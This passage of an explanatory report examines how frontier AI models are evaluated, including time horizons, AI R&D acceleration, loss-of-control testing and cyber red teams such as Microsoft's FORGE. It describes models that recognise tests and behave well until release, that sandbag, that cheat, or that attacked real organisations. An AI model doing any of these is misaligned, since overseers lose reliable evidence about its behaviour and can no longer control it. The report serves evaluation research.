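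This may explain part of the gap that *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) describes between forecasts and companies' own data. At 80 per cent success, horizons estimated from METR's work are 33 times as long as those OpenAI has seen internally, and 41 times as long as Google's. Those estimates are converted from each model's score on a general capability index rather than measured directly by METR, so the conversion could also account for some of the gap. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) provides separate evidence that real work is harder. It tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

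### Testing AI research ability

Evaluators pay particular attention to a model's skill at AI research because a skilled model could help build more capable successors, which might bring every other danger sooner. Seven of the tasks Kwa and colleagues used come from RE-Bench, a set of difficult engineering problems in machine-learning research. Each has a numerical score, so the grading is automatic. But someone had to choose problems that resemble what researchers do and decide what counts as a good result, and a penetration tester would have little basis for either decision.

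Research also involves choosing what to work on, which no program can score. METR's November update included some tasks that require such judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers marked the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR still rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

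Another approach is to measure how much a model speeds up a researcher. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what Opus 4.6 users achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Every participant had a model, so the pilot did not measure uplift over working without AI. The speed-up on one optimisation task may be much larger than the speed-up across a whole research project.

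Evaluators can avoid that problem by studying a company's actual progress. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access to internal evidence. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the main conclusion is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the acceleration.

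Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Security experience helps little with the central difficulty of estimating how fast the research would have gone without AI.

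Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic's own policy sets a threshold with two parts. AI capabilities must be advancing, or about to advance, twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI must be a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic has said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

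### Microsoft's thresholds for autonomy

Microsoft states its autonomy levels largely in terms of human working time:

| Level | What the model can do by itself |
|---|---|
| Low | Complete a small number of basic tasks, including software tasks that take a person less than an hour |
| Medium | Complete more complex tasks, including software tasks that take a person a few hours, but with human help when complex errors occur or the environment changes |
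| High | Complete a range of general tasks that would take a person several days, and correct complex errors; or complete the vast majority of coding tasks as well as a human expert |
| Critical | Fully automate AI research and development at a fraction of the cost of human labour, greatly accelerating it |

These levels are easier to test than Microsoft's levels for hacking and biology, which depend on whether a model gives someone "meaningful" help. METR's measurements are directly relevant because they use the same unit. However, Microsoft doesn't say how reliably a model must complete the tasks, which could change the rating. A 27-hour horizon at 50 per cent success is more than three eight-hour working days, which points to "high". If horizons at 80 per cent success are still four to six times shorter, the same model's would be between 4.5 and 7 hours, which is closer to "medium".

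A model could also reach "high" through its coding alone, even if it were poor at other long tasks. Microsoft's top level, "critical", requires full automation, while Anthropic's threshold depends on the pace of progress. A model that doubled that pace while people still chose the research directions could cross Anthropic's threshold but not Microsoft's.

A security team could run many of the software tasks needed for a rating up to "high". For a "critical" rating, it would need machine-learning researchers to break AI development into its parts and judge whether the model can do each one.

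### Whether a model would act against its operators

Microsoft defines loss of control as a model's ability to undermine human control, for example through deception, until people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model. The February 2026 framework sets no levels for this risk, and Microsoft is still researching how to test for it. Its red team can therefore look for worrying behaviour, but the company has published no standard for how much of it is unacceptable.

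Other developers were also slow to include the risk. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) compared the policies of 12 companies. At least ten covered hacking and six covered automated AI research, but only Google DeepMind, Naver and xAI listed misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) or loss of control among their main risks.

Evaluators assess loss-of-control risk partly by measuring a model's abilities, because a model that can't carry out a long plan or work without supervision is unlikely to escape control, whatever its inclinations. They also test whether a model is inclined to break rules by giving it a realistic task and an opportunity to break one, then recording whether it does. Other tests check whether monitoring would catch misconduct. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) presents research on ability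 and monitoring as parts of one assessment of loss-of-control risk.

Inclination is the hardest of these to measure because the same action can have different causes. An agent that deletes a log file during a test may be hiding something, or it may be freeing space on a full disk. A security tester would notice the deletion and could identify what was lost. To find out why the agent did it, researchers would have to repeat the run many times with small changes, such as a larger disk or a clear instruction to keep all logs. Anthropic did this when it reran one of the 2026 incidents with altered evidence. Designing such experiments is closer to behavioural science than to penetration testing.

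A strategic model that recognises a test and wants to be released has a reason to behave well until the test is over. A long run of clean tests therefore puts an upper bound on the likely rate of misconduct only in conditions where the model behaves as it did in the test. If the model can tell testing from real use, another thousand clean runs in the same environment would add very little evidence about its behaviour after release.

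The same concern affects tests of ability, because sandbagging would undermine the argument that a model is too weak to escape control. METR checked for sandbagging when it evaluated GPT-5 before the model's 2025 release. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI system reviewed the model's written reasoning, which helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming strategically. The review also found many cases of cheating. METR also asked OpenAI to complete a checklist of assurances, and the answers made METR more confident that the results were not misleading.

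This was a reasonable method for GPT-5, but it works only if the model's reasoning is an adequate guide to its behaviour and the developer's answers are accurate. METR expected that extending the approach to more capable models would take considerable work. The argument from inability is also weaker now that time horizons have grown from about two hours to as much as 27 hours.

Security experience is most useful in testing how well AI agents are monitored. Companies already plan for employees who might turn against them, so security teams know how to limit access, keep records that an insider can't alter, and check whether an alarm would sound. They also know that a seemingly accurate alarm can be nearly useless when what it detects is rare. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 1 of every 10,000 runs, and a monitor catches 90 per cent of the bad runs but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the good ones.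 In a million runs, it would raise about 90 correct alarms and 10,000 false ones, so somebody would have to investigate roughly 112 alarms to find each real case.

Tests of a model's inclinations are arguably further from ordinary security work than biological evaluations are. Security teams lack the knowledge that biological evaluations require, but they can hire or consult biologists, and a cell culture grows the same way whether or not it is part of a test. Behavioural researchers can help a team design better experiments on a model, but they have no settled way to show that a model that behaves well in a test will also do so after release.

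## How teams with and without security backgrounds compare

Researchers and practitioners disagree about whether AI red teaming belongs to computer security. They mostly argue about attacks on AI systems rather than attacks by them, so the debate is only partly relevant to who should measure a model's hacking ability. Comparing the teams that measure it gives more direct evidence, but they differ in so many other ways that it is hard to attribute their results to their backgrounds.

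### Whether AI red teaming is a branch of security

Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that AI red teaming is a "domain-specific evolution" of cyber red teaming, in which a team imitates a real adversary to test an organisation's defences. They reason that a model in an AI product usually sits inside layers of ordinary software, and that an attacker targets whichever part is weakest. A team that tests only the model, or only the software around it, is therefore not imitating a real attacker.

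Sinha and colleagues cite a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming, which found that the two communities mostly work separately. None of the cyber papers described a team exploiting an AI component, and none of the AI papers described scanning a system or agreeing on terms before the test. They think AI red teams should adopt security's rules of engagement, threat modelling, tools, and procedures for disclosing flaws, because inventing replacements would be slower and more expensive. Security teams have already adapted to the internet, cloud services and connected devices.

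Opponents of Sinha and colleagues argue that AI differs in kind from other software and needs its own disclosure centres and bug bounties. They add that security practices could impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing quickly. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers don't care whether a weakness counts as an AI problem or a software problem. That is a good answer for a product like an email assistant, but it is weaker for a capability evaluation, where nobody is attacking the model and evaluators want to know what it could do to someone else's network.

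Dane Sherrets of HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, makes a similar point to CSO Online, comparing the model to an engine and saying testers should "red team the entire car". Someone measuring a model's capability instead needs to build the most capable system they can around it, with better tools, more memory and more computation than the customer's product provides.

Some security practices are also useful in evaluating AI models. Every capability evaluation needs a threat model, and clear rules of engagement would probably have prevented some of the 2026 incidents in which models attacked real organisations. Disclosure procedures help less. Sinha and colleagues point out that many AI vulnerabilities have no known fix, whereas ordinary software vulnerabilities can often be fixed with a small code change. A model's ability to write exploits is even harder to deal with, because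 defenders want the same skill to test their own systems.

Sinha and colleagues advise security teams to consult psychologists or sociologists about harms to people's wellbeing, and chemists or virologists about weapons. They also accept that misalignment fits poorly into security's usual threat models because the software itself becomes the adversary, although they see a parallel with insider threats. In 2025 they judged that misaligned systems appeared to pose very little risk, but that judgement looks dated after the incidents of 2026.

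Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, 2025) also want AI teams to use more of security's methods, such as MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. But they argue that cybersecurity has reduced red teaming to an adversarial exercise, when its original purpose was to challenge an organisation's assumptions. They propose that teams question an AI system at seven stages, from inception to retirement, starting with whether the problem needs AI at all. Engineers would look for flaws in the model, while policy experts, ethicists and specialists in the relevant field would examine its wider effects.

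Most capability evaluations happen too late for the questions Majumdar and colleagues want to ask first. Microsoft's AI Red Team assessed MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, the company's small hacking model, after training was complete. Reviewers could have asked at inception whether to build the model and who should have access to it. Majumdar and colleagues' division of labour does suit the last step of an evaluation, when somebody has to decide what a score means for a hospital or a power company. For hacking, the relevant specialists are security professionals.

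People at Microsoft hold views somewhere between these positions. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *An Inside look at Microsoft's AI Red Team* (2025), Siva Kumar, who leads the team, said that AI red teaming and traditional cybersecurity are the same "in one important way": both are a continuous contest with attackers who adapt. But he has hired from well outside security, and his colleague Pete Bryan told CSO Online that the work needs "skillsets that are much broader". Bryan nevertheless expects AI and traditional red teaming to merge, partly because everyone will be using AI in their work. If he is right, security teams will become more familiar with models, but they won't learn to run a randomised trial from that alone.

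An article in SecurityBrief, a technology news site, proposes treating adversarial red teaming as "a security method in service of safety outcomes". It warns that organisations tend to staff and measure "security-only" work like any other security work. Measurement is a particular concern in capability evaluation. Ciaran Martin, founder of the UK's NCSC, says in Microsoft Research's podcast series *AI Testing and Evaluation* that metrics for what works in cybersecurity are "very, very hard to come by". Security chiefs usually struggle to tell company leaders how much a new protection will reduce their risk. So although security professionals know a lot about attackers, their field has few settled ways of quantifying that knowledge.

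### Who builds the cyber tests

AI developers rely on different people to test for each kind of danger. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the non-profit Future of Life Institute grades nine AI companies, describes the tests each company has published. The table combines this information with the work described in earlier sections.

| Team | Where its cyber expertise comes from | Examples of its cyber work | Biology and autonomy |
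|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Its own specialists, the NCSC and the security company SpecterOps | The Last Ones and Zero Energy, both simulated networks | Tests both |
| Google DeepMind | Google's offensive security experts and Mandiant's investigations | 50 challenges based on the costliest stages of real attacks | Expert-written biology scenarios and an outside laboratory trial; machine-learning research tasks |
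| Anthropic | Its own researchers, Irregular and UK AISI | Exploits for known Firefox flaws | Nine biology and two chemistry experts for Claude Opus 4.7; tracks the pace of AI progress |
| OpenAI | Its own staff, Irregular, UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | 15 simulated networks and an open-ended search for flaws in hardened software | SecureBio and CAISI for biology; bugs from its own research for autonomy |
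| Meta | Its own staff and Irregular | Hacking puzzles and social engineering tests | Outside biodefence consultants; software and research tasks |
| Irregular | A specialist security company | Challenges and test environments for several developers | Developers mainly hire it for cyber tests |
| University groups | Academic researchers | Cybench, CyberGym and CVE-Bench | These suites cover only hacking |
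| Microsoft's FORGE Lab | Winners of a US government hacking-AI contest | MDASH, which finds flaws in software | Outside its remit |

Security specialists took part in most of this cyber work, as did biologists in the biology tests that these companies describe in any detail. This is sensible, but it leaves nothing to compare. To measure how much penetration testers lose by working without biologists, someone would have to have them run biology tests without biologists.

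xAI comes closest to showing what a developer can do with little cyber testing of its own. According to the Future of Life Institute, its published cyber evaluation of Grok 4.1 consisted of Cybench and a question set called WMDP Cyber. A public test suite lets any competent engineer borrow the expertise of the people who built it. The loan runs out once models have saturated the suite, as they have with Cybench.

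Teams with different specialities also adopt each other's methods. AISI has adopted METR's time horizon for its hacking tests, and METR runs its own tests in AISI's Inspect framework. Neither had to retrain in the other's speciality first, so a team's original background is a poor guide to what it can do a few years later.

Microsoft's AI Red Team is hard to classify because it has roots in computer security, but Tori Westerhoff, who runs its operations, trained in neuroscience. She also leads its "dangerous capability testing", according to Microsoft Research. She says her training helped her learn to attack AI, since much of that work resembles manipulating people. Westerhoff compares the team to a car's indicator light, which reveals a problem but is not "the full workup", a job she assigns to measurement and evaluations.

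### Microsoft's FORGE Lab

FORGE (Frontier Offensive Research and Generative Exploitation) is the Microsoft group with the strongest record in offensive research. Its leader, Georgia Tech professor Taesoo Kim, and several colleagues came from Team Atlanta, which won the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Their winning system found and repaired real flaws in open-source software without human help. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) says the main lesson they brought was how much engineering it takes to make a language model audit code at a professional level.

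They applied that lesson in MDASH, the system in which MAI-Cyber-1-Flash works. Kim said in an interview with Microsoft that a single agent told to "find bugs" wastes time deciding what to look for, and that one long prompt covering every kind of flaw distracts it. MDASH therefore has more than 100 agents, each with a narrow assignment, such as looking only for flaws similar to a particular past vulnerability.

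Other agents then argue over each finding. One plays the software's developer, who tends to insist that the program is behaving as intended. Another plays an exploit writer, who argues that the flaw is worth fixing. Kim's team designed this debate after many such conversations with real developers. Finally, an agent tries to prove that the flaw exists, for example by building a PDF file that crashes a flawed PDF viewer.

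FORGE researchers have used the system on some of the world's most heavily examined software. Their work on the Linux kernel led to 33 catalogued vulnerabilities, 38 accepted fixes and eight demonstrated exploits that give an ordinary user full control of a machine, according to *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026). *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust* (Bae, 2026) describes flaws that the lab found with Hyenas, its research version of MDASH, in the standard libraries of Rust, a programming language designed to prevent memory errors. By December, Hyenas had found 266 catalogued vulnerabilities, including one in Windows' networking code that could let an attacker run commands remotely, according to *AI vulnerability discovery runs inside the Windows build pipeline* (Zorz, 2026).

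This is an outstanding record of finding flaws, but FORGE was not trying to measure how dangerous any particular model is. Combining several models and keeping whatever works is a good way to secure Windows. To judge one model, an evaluator would need to know which findings depended on it and how often it failed. The lab's experience is most relevant to elicitation.

FORGE also helped create a capability that Microsoft's AI Red Team then had to assess. Kim says his group gave the developers of MAI-Cyber-1-Flash data from past scans and worked with them on the model's training environment. Both FORGE and the AI Red Team have security backgrounds, but FORGE was helping the model get better at finding flaws while the AI Red Team was checking whether it was safe to release.

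### Different teams, same model

Teams that test the same model usually use different tasks. OpenAI, Irregular, CAISI and UK AISI all examined GPT-5.5's hacking ability. OpenAI used its own puzzles and simulated networks, Irregular used its own challenge suites, and AISI used its own tasks and ranges, allowing 50 or 100 million tokens per attempt. A team that reported a higher success rate might have been better at elicitation or might have set easier tasks.

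Tests of two Claude models gave very different results. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.7 was "roughly similar" to Opus 4.6 in cyber capabilities. On Anthropic's Firefox test, Opus 4.7 gained partial control more than twice as often as Opus 4.6, but on ExploitGym it captured only a quarter as many flags.

Both results could be right. Anthropic had experimented during training with ways to reduce Opus 4.7's cyber abilities, and this may have affected some tasks more than others. ExploitGym turned off the safety filters, but that would not undo changes made in training. Both teams knew how to build exploitation tests, so a security background did not guarantee agreement even on which model was better at hacking.

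CyberGym gives a closer comparison because every team attempts the same 1,507 flaws. TrendAI, a security company, published selected rankings from August 2026:

| System | Builder | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AESIR | TrendAI | 97.0% |
| Sangfor AI | Sangfor | 93.2% |
| Whitzard | Fudan University | 91.2% |
| MDASH | Microsoft | 91.0% |
| Wiz Atlas | Wiz | 90.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 84.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 83.8% |

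TrendAI says that its closest competitors all build on the same frontier models and that the differences come entirely from engineering. On these figures, its own system failed about 45 tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol about 234. Georgia Tech's *Professor Kim Leads New Cybersecurity Initiative at Microsoft* says that MDASH scored 96 per cent in July by combining MAI-Cyber-1-Flash with GPT-5.4, beating both Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at nearly half the computing cost. GPT-5.4 was an older model by then, and on ExploitGym it had captured less than a third as many flags as GPT-5.5.

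This ranking is the best evidence that security engineers can get more out of a model than a standard test does. A developer that reported only the bare model's score would underestimate what a well-equipped attacker could achieve with it. But the ranking does not show that the engineers' security background caused the higher scores. The leading systems may have used more attempts or combined several models, and TrendAI's selection includes no comparable team of machine-learning engineers without security experience. TrendAI is also advertising its own product. Its table gives MDASH a lower score than Microsoft announced in July, so some entries may be out of date.

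Differences in access and budget also make it hard to compare teams across the wider record. Developers can test unreleased models and versions that don't refuse requests, while university groups often have to use commercially available models. Budgets vary widely too. Team Atlanta spent more than 100 billion tokens on one OpenAI model during its two-year contest, enough for 2,000 attempts at AISI's budget of 50 million tokens per attempt. A less experienced team with that much computation might outperform a more experienced one without it.

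Hiring also makes it harder to separate teams with security backgrounds from those without, as it has at Microsoft's AI Red Team. Teams in some fields can also disclose more of their findings than teams in others. FORGE can publish a count of the vulnerabilities it finds, while a biology team would probably have to keep an equally serious finding secret.

A fair test would give several teams of each kind the same model, tasks, budget and deadline, and compare the best performance each team got from the model. With only one team of each kind, a single gifted engineer could decide the result.

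### What experts add when models find their own routes

Security expertise may also be losing some of its value. Evaluators once needed to know how to break into a system to test whether a model could, but models now find routes that evaluators did not plan, as GPT-5.5 did on ExploitGym and OpenAI's latest models did on Zero Energy.

Forescout, a security company, tested models on OpenNDS, software that manages login pages for public Wi-Fi. Using simple prompts and an existing agent framework with its own additions, it found four previously unknown vulnerabilities, including one its analysts had missed when they examined the software by hand. Forescout says that the most capable models it tested, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, no longer need complex prompts to find and exploit flaws. If so, evaluators need less skill to elicit at least some of a strong model's capabilities.

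APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) gives more credit to the engineering. Its author built a workflow for finding vulnerabilities and reports using it with commercially available models to reproduce the kind of findings that made the restricted Mythos Preview famous. The two accounts are compatible, since a strong model can succeed on some targets with a simple prompt, and a good workflow can help both strong and weaker models with harder ones.

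Kim's description of MDASH suggests that security expertise matters more for finding deeper bugs. A general-purpose agent accounts for more than half of the bugs MDASH finds, but these are relatively shallow. Specialised agents, which FORGE bases on past vulnerabilities and their patches, find flaws that the general-purpose agent would miss. But Kim's team also uses a research agent to turn that material into new specialised agents, so AI is taking over some of the work of passing on expertise. Kim wants to automate the whole process of finding and fixing flaws.

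He still sees gaps in agents' abilities. They have difficulty with side channels, which reveal secrets through clues such as how long a program takes to run, and with programs that depart from a long formal specification. An evaluator who knew about these gaps could write tasks that stay hard for longer, or notice when a new model closes one.

Experienced people can also help decide whether a failure is final. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) describes an agent developing an exploit for the Linux kernel. The agent tried for two days to get round a built-in protection that kept killing the process before the agent could use the flaw. It later completed an exploit that ran its own code on a modern version of Linux with several defences switched on. An evaluator who had stopped the run on the second day might have concluded that nobody could exploit the flaw. Someone who had written kernel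 exploits would have been better able to tell whether there was a way round the protection.

The need for human attack planners is therefore shrinking faster than the need for people who can check results. AISI could recognise success on Zero Energy without foreseeing the attack route, because recovering the administrator's password hash proved it. It took more expertise to notice that a mistake in the router had made the network easier to enter. The best AI judge did well enough on ExploitGym that some of this checking may soon be automated too, but evaluators will still need someone who can read an exploit when a model judges its own work.

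### The case for government testing

Microsoft's December 2026 proposal would add government expertise that neither security companies nor AI developers have. Developers would evaluate their own models, qualified outsiders would assess them, and the government would test for the most consequential risks. The government tests would be mandatory before release for the most advanced models. Microsoft argues that these models may have new abilities and poorly understood risks, and that "government expertise and sensitive data" are especially valuable in assessing them.

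The second reason is probably stronger for biological and nuclear weapons than for hacking. Companies can learn from far more real break-ins than biological attacks, and secrecy rules prevent them from seeing much of what governments know about biological and nuclear weapons. Governments also have intelligence about hostile states' hacking operations, which would help with the highly skilled attackers that most developers' thresholds barely address.

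Governments do not yet have everything they would need for this testing. Microsoft calls on them to invest in testing science, secure infrastructure and expertise, and to build on methods companies have already developed. With the NCSC's help, AISI built one of the most demanding public tests of hacking ability, but it also left models with open internet access and took three days to notice that they were misusing it.

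Microsoft also has a commercial interest in the rules. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft president urges mandatory safety testing for advanced AI* (2026) reports that its president, Brad Smith, called for US legislation. Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft doesn't follow the AI safety rules it just pitched to Congress*, accuses the company of double standards and suggests it is "pulling up the ladder on smaller rivals". Mandatory tests could well burden small developers, though the proposal reserves them for the most advanced models, which few small companies build. Microsoft's motives do not affect whether governments hold useful information.

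Under the proposal, governments would also agree on common test specifications, standards of evidence and qualifications for evaluators, and hold joint testing exercises. To set the qualifications, they would have to decide how much a career in penetration testing should count towards a licence to test models for biological risk or loss of control. Joint exercises could provide evidence for that decision if several teams tested the same model on the same tasks with the same budget and published who was on each team.
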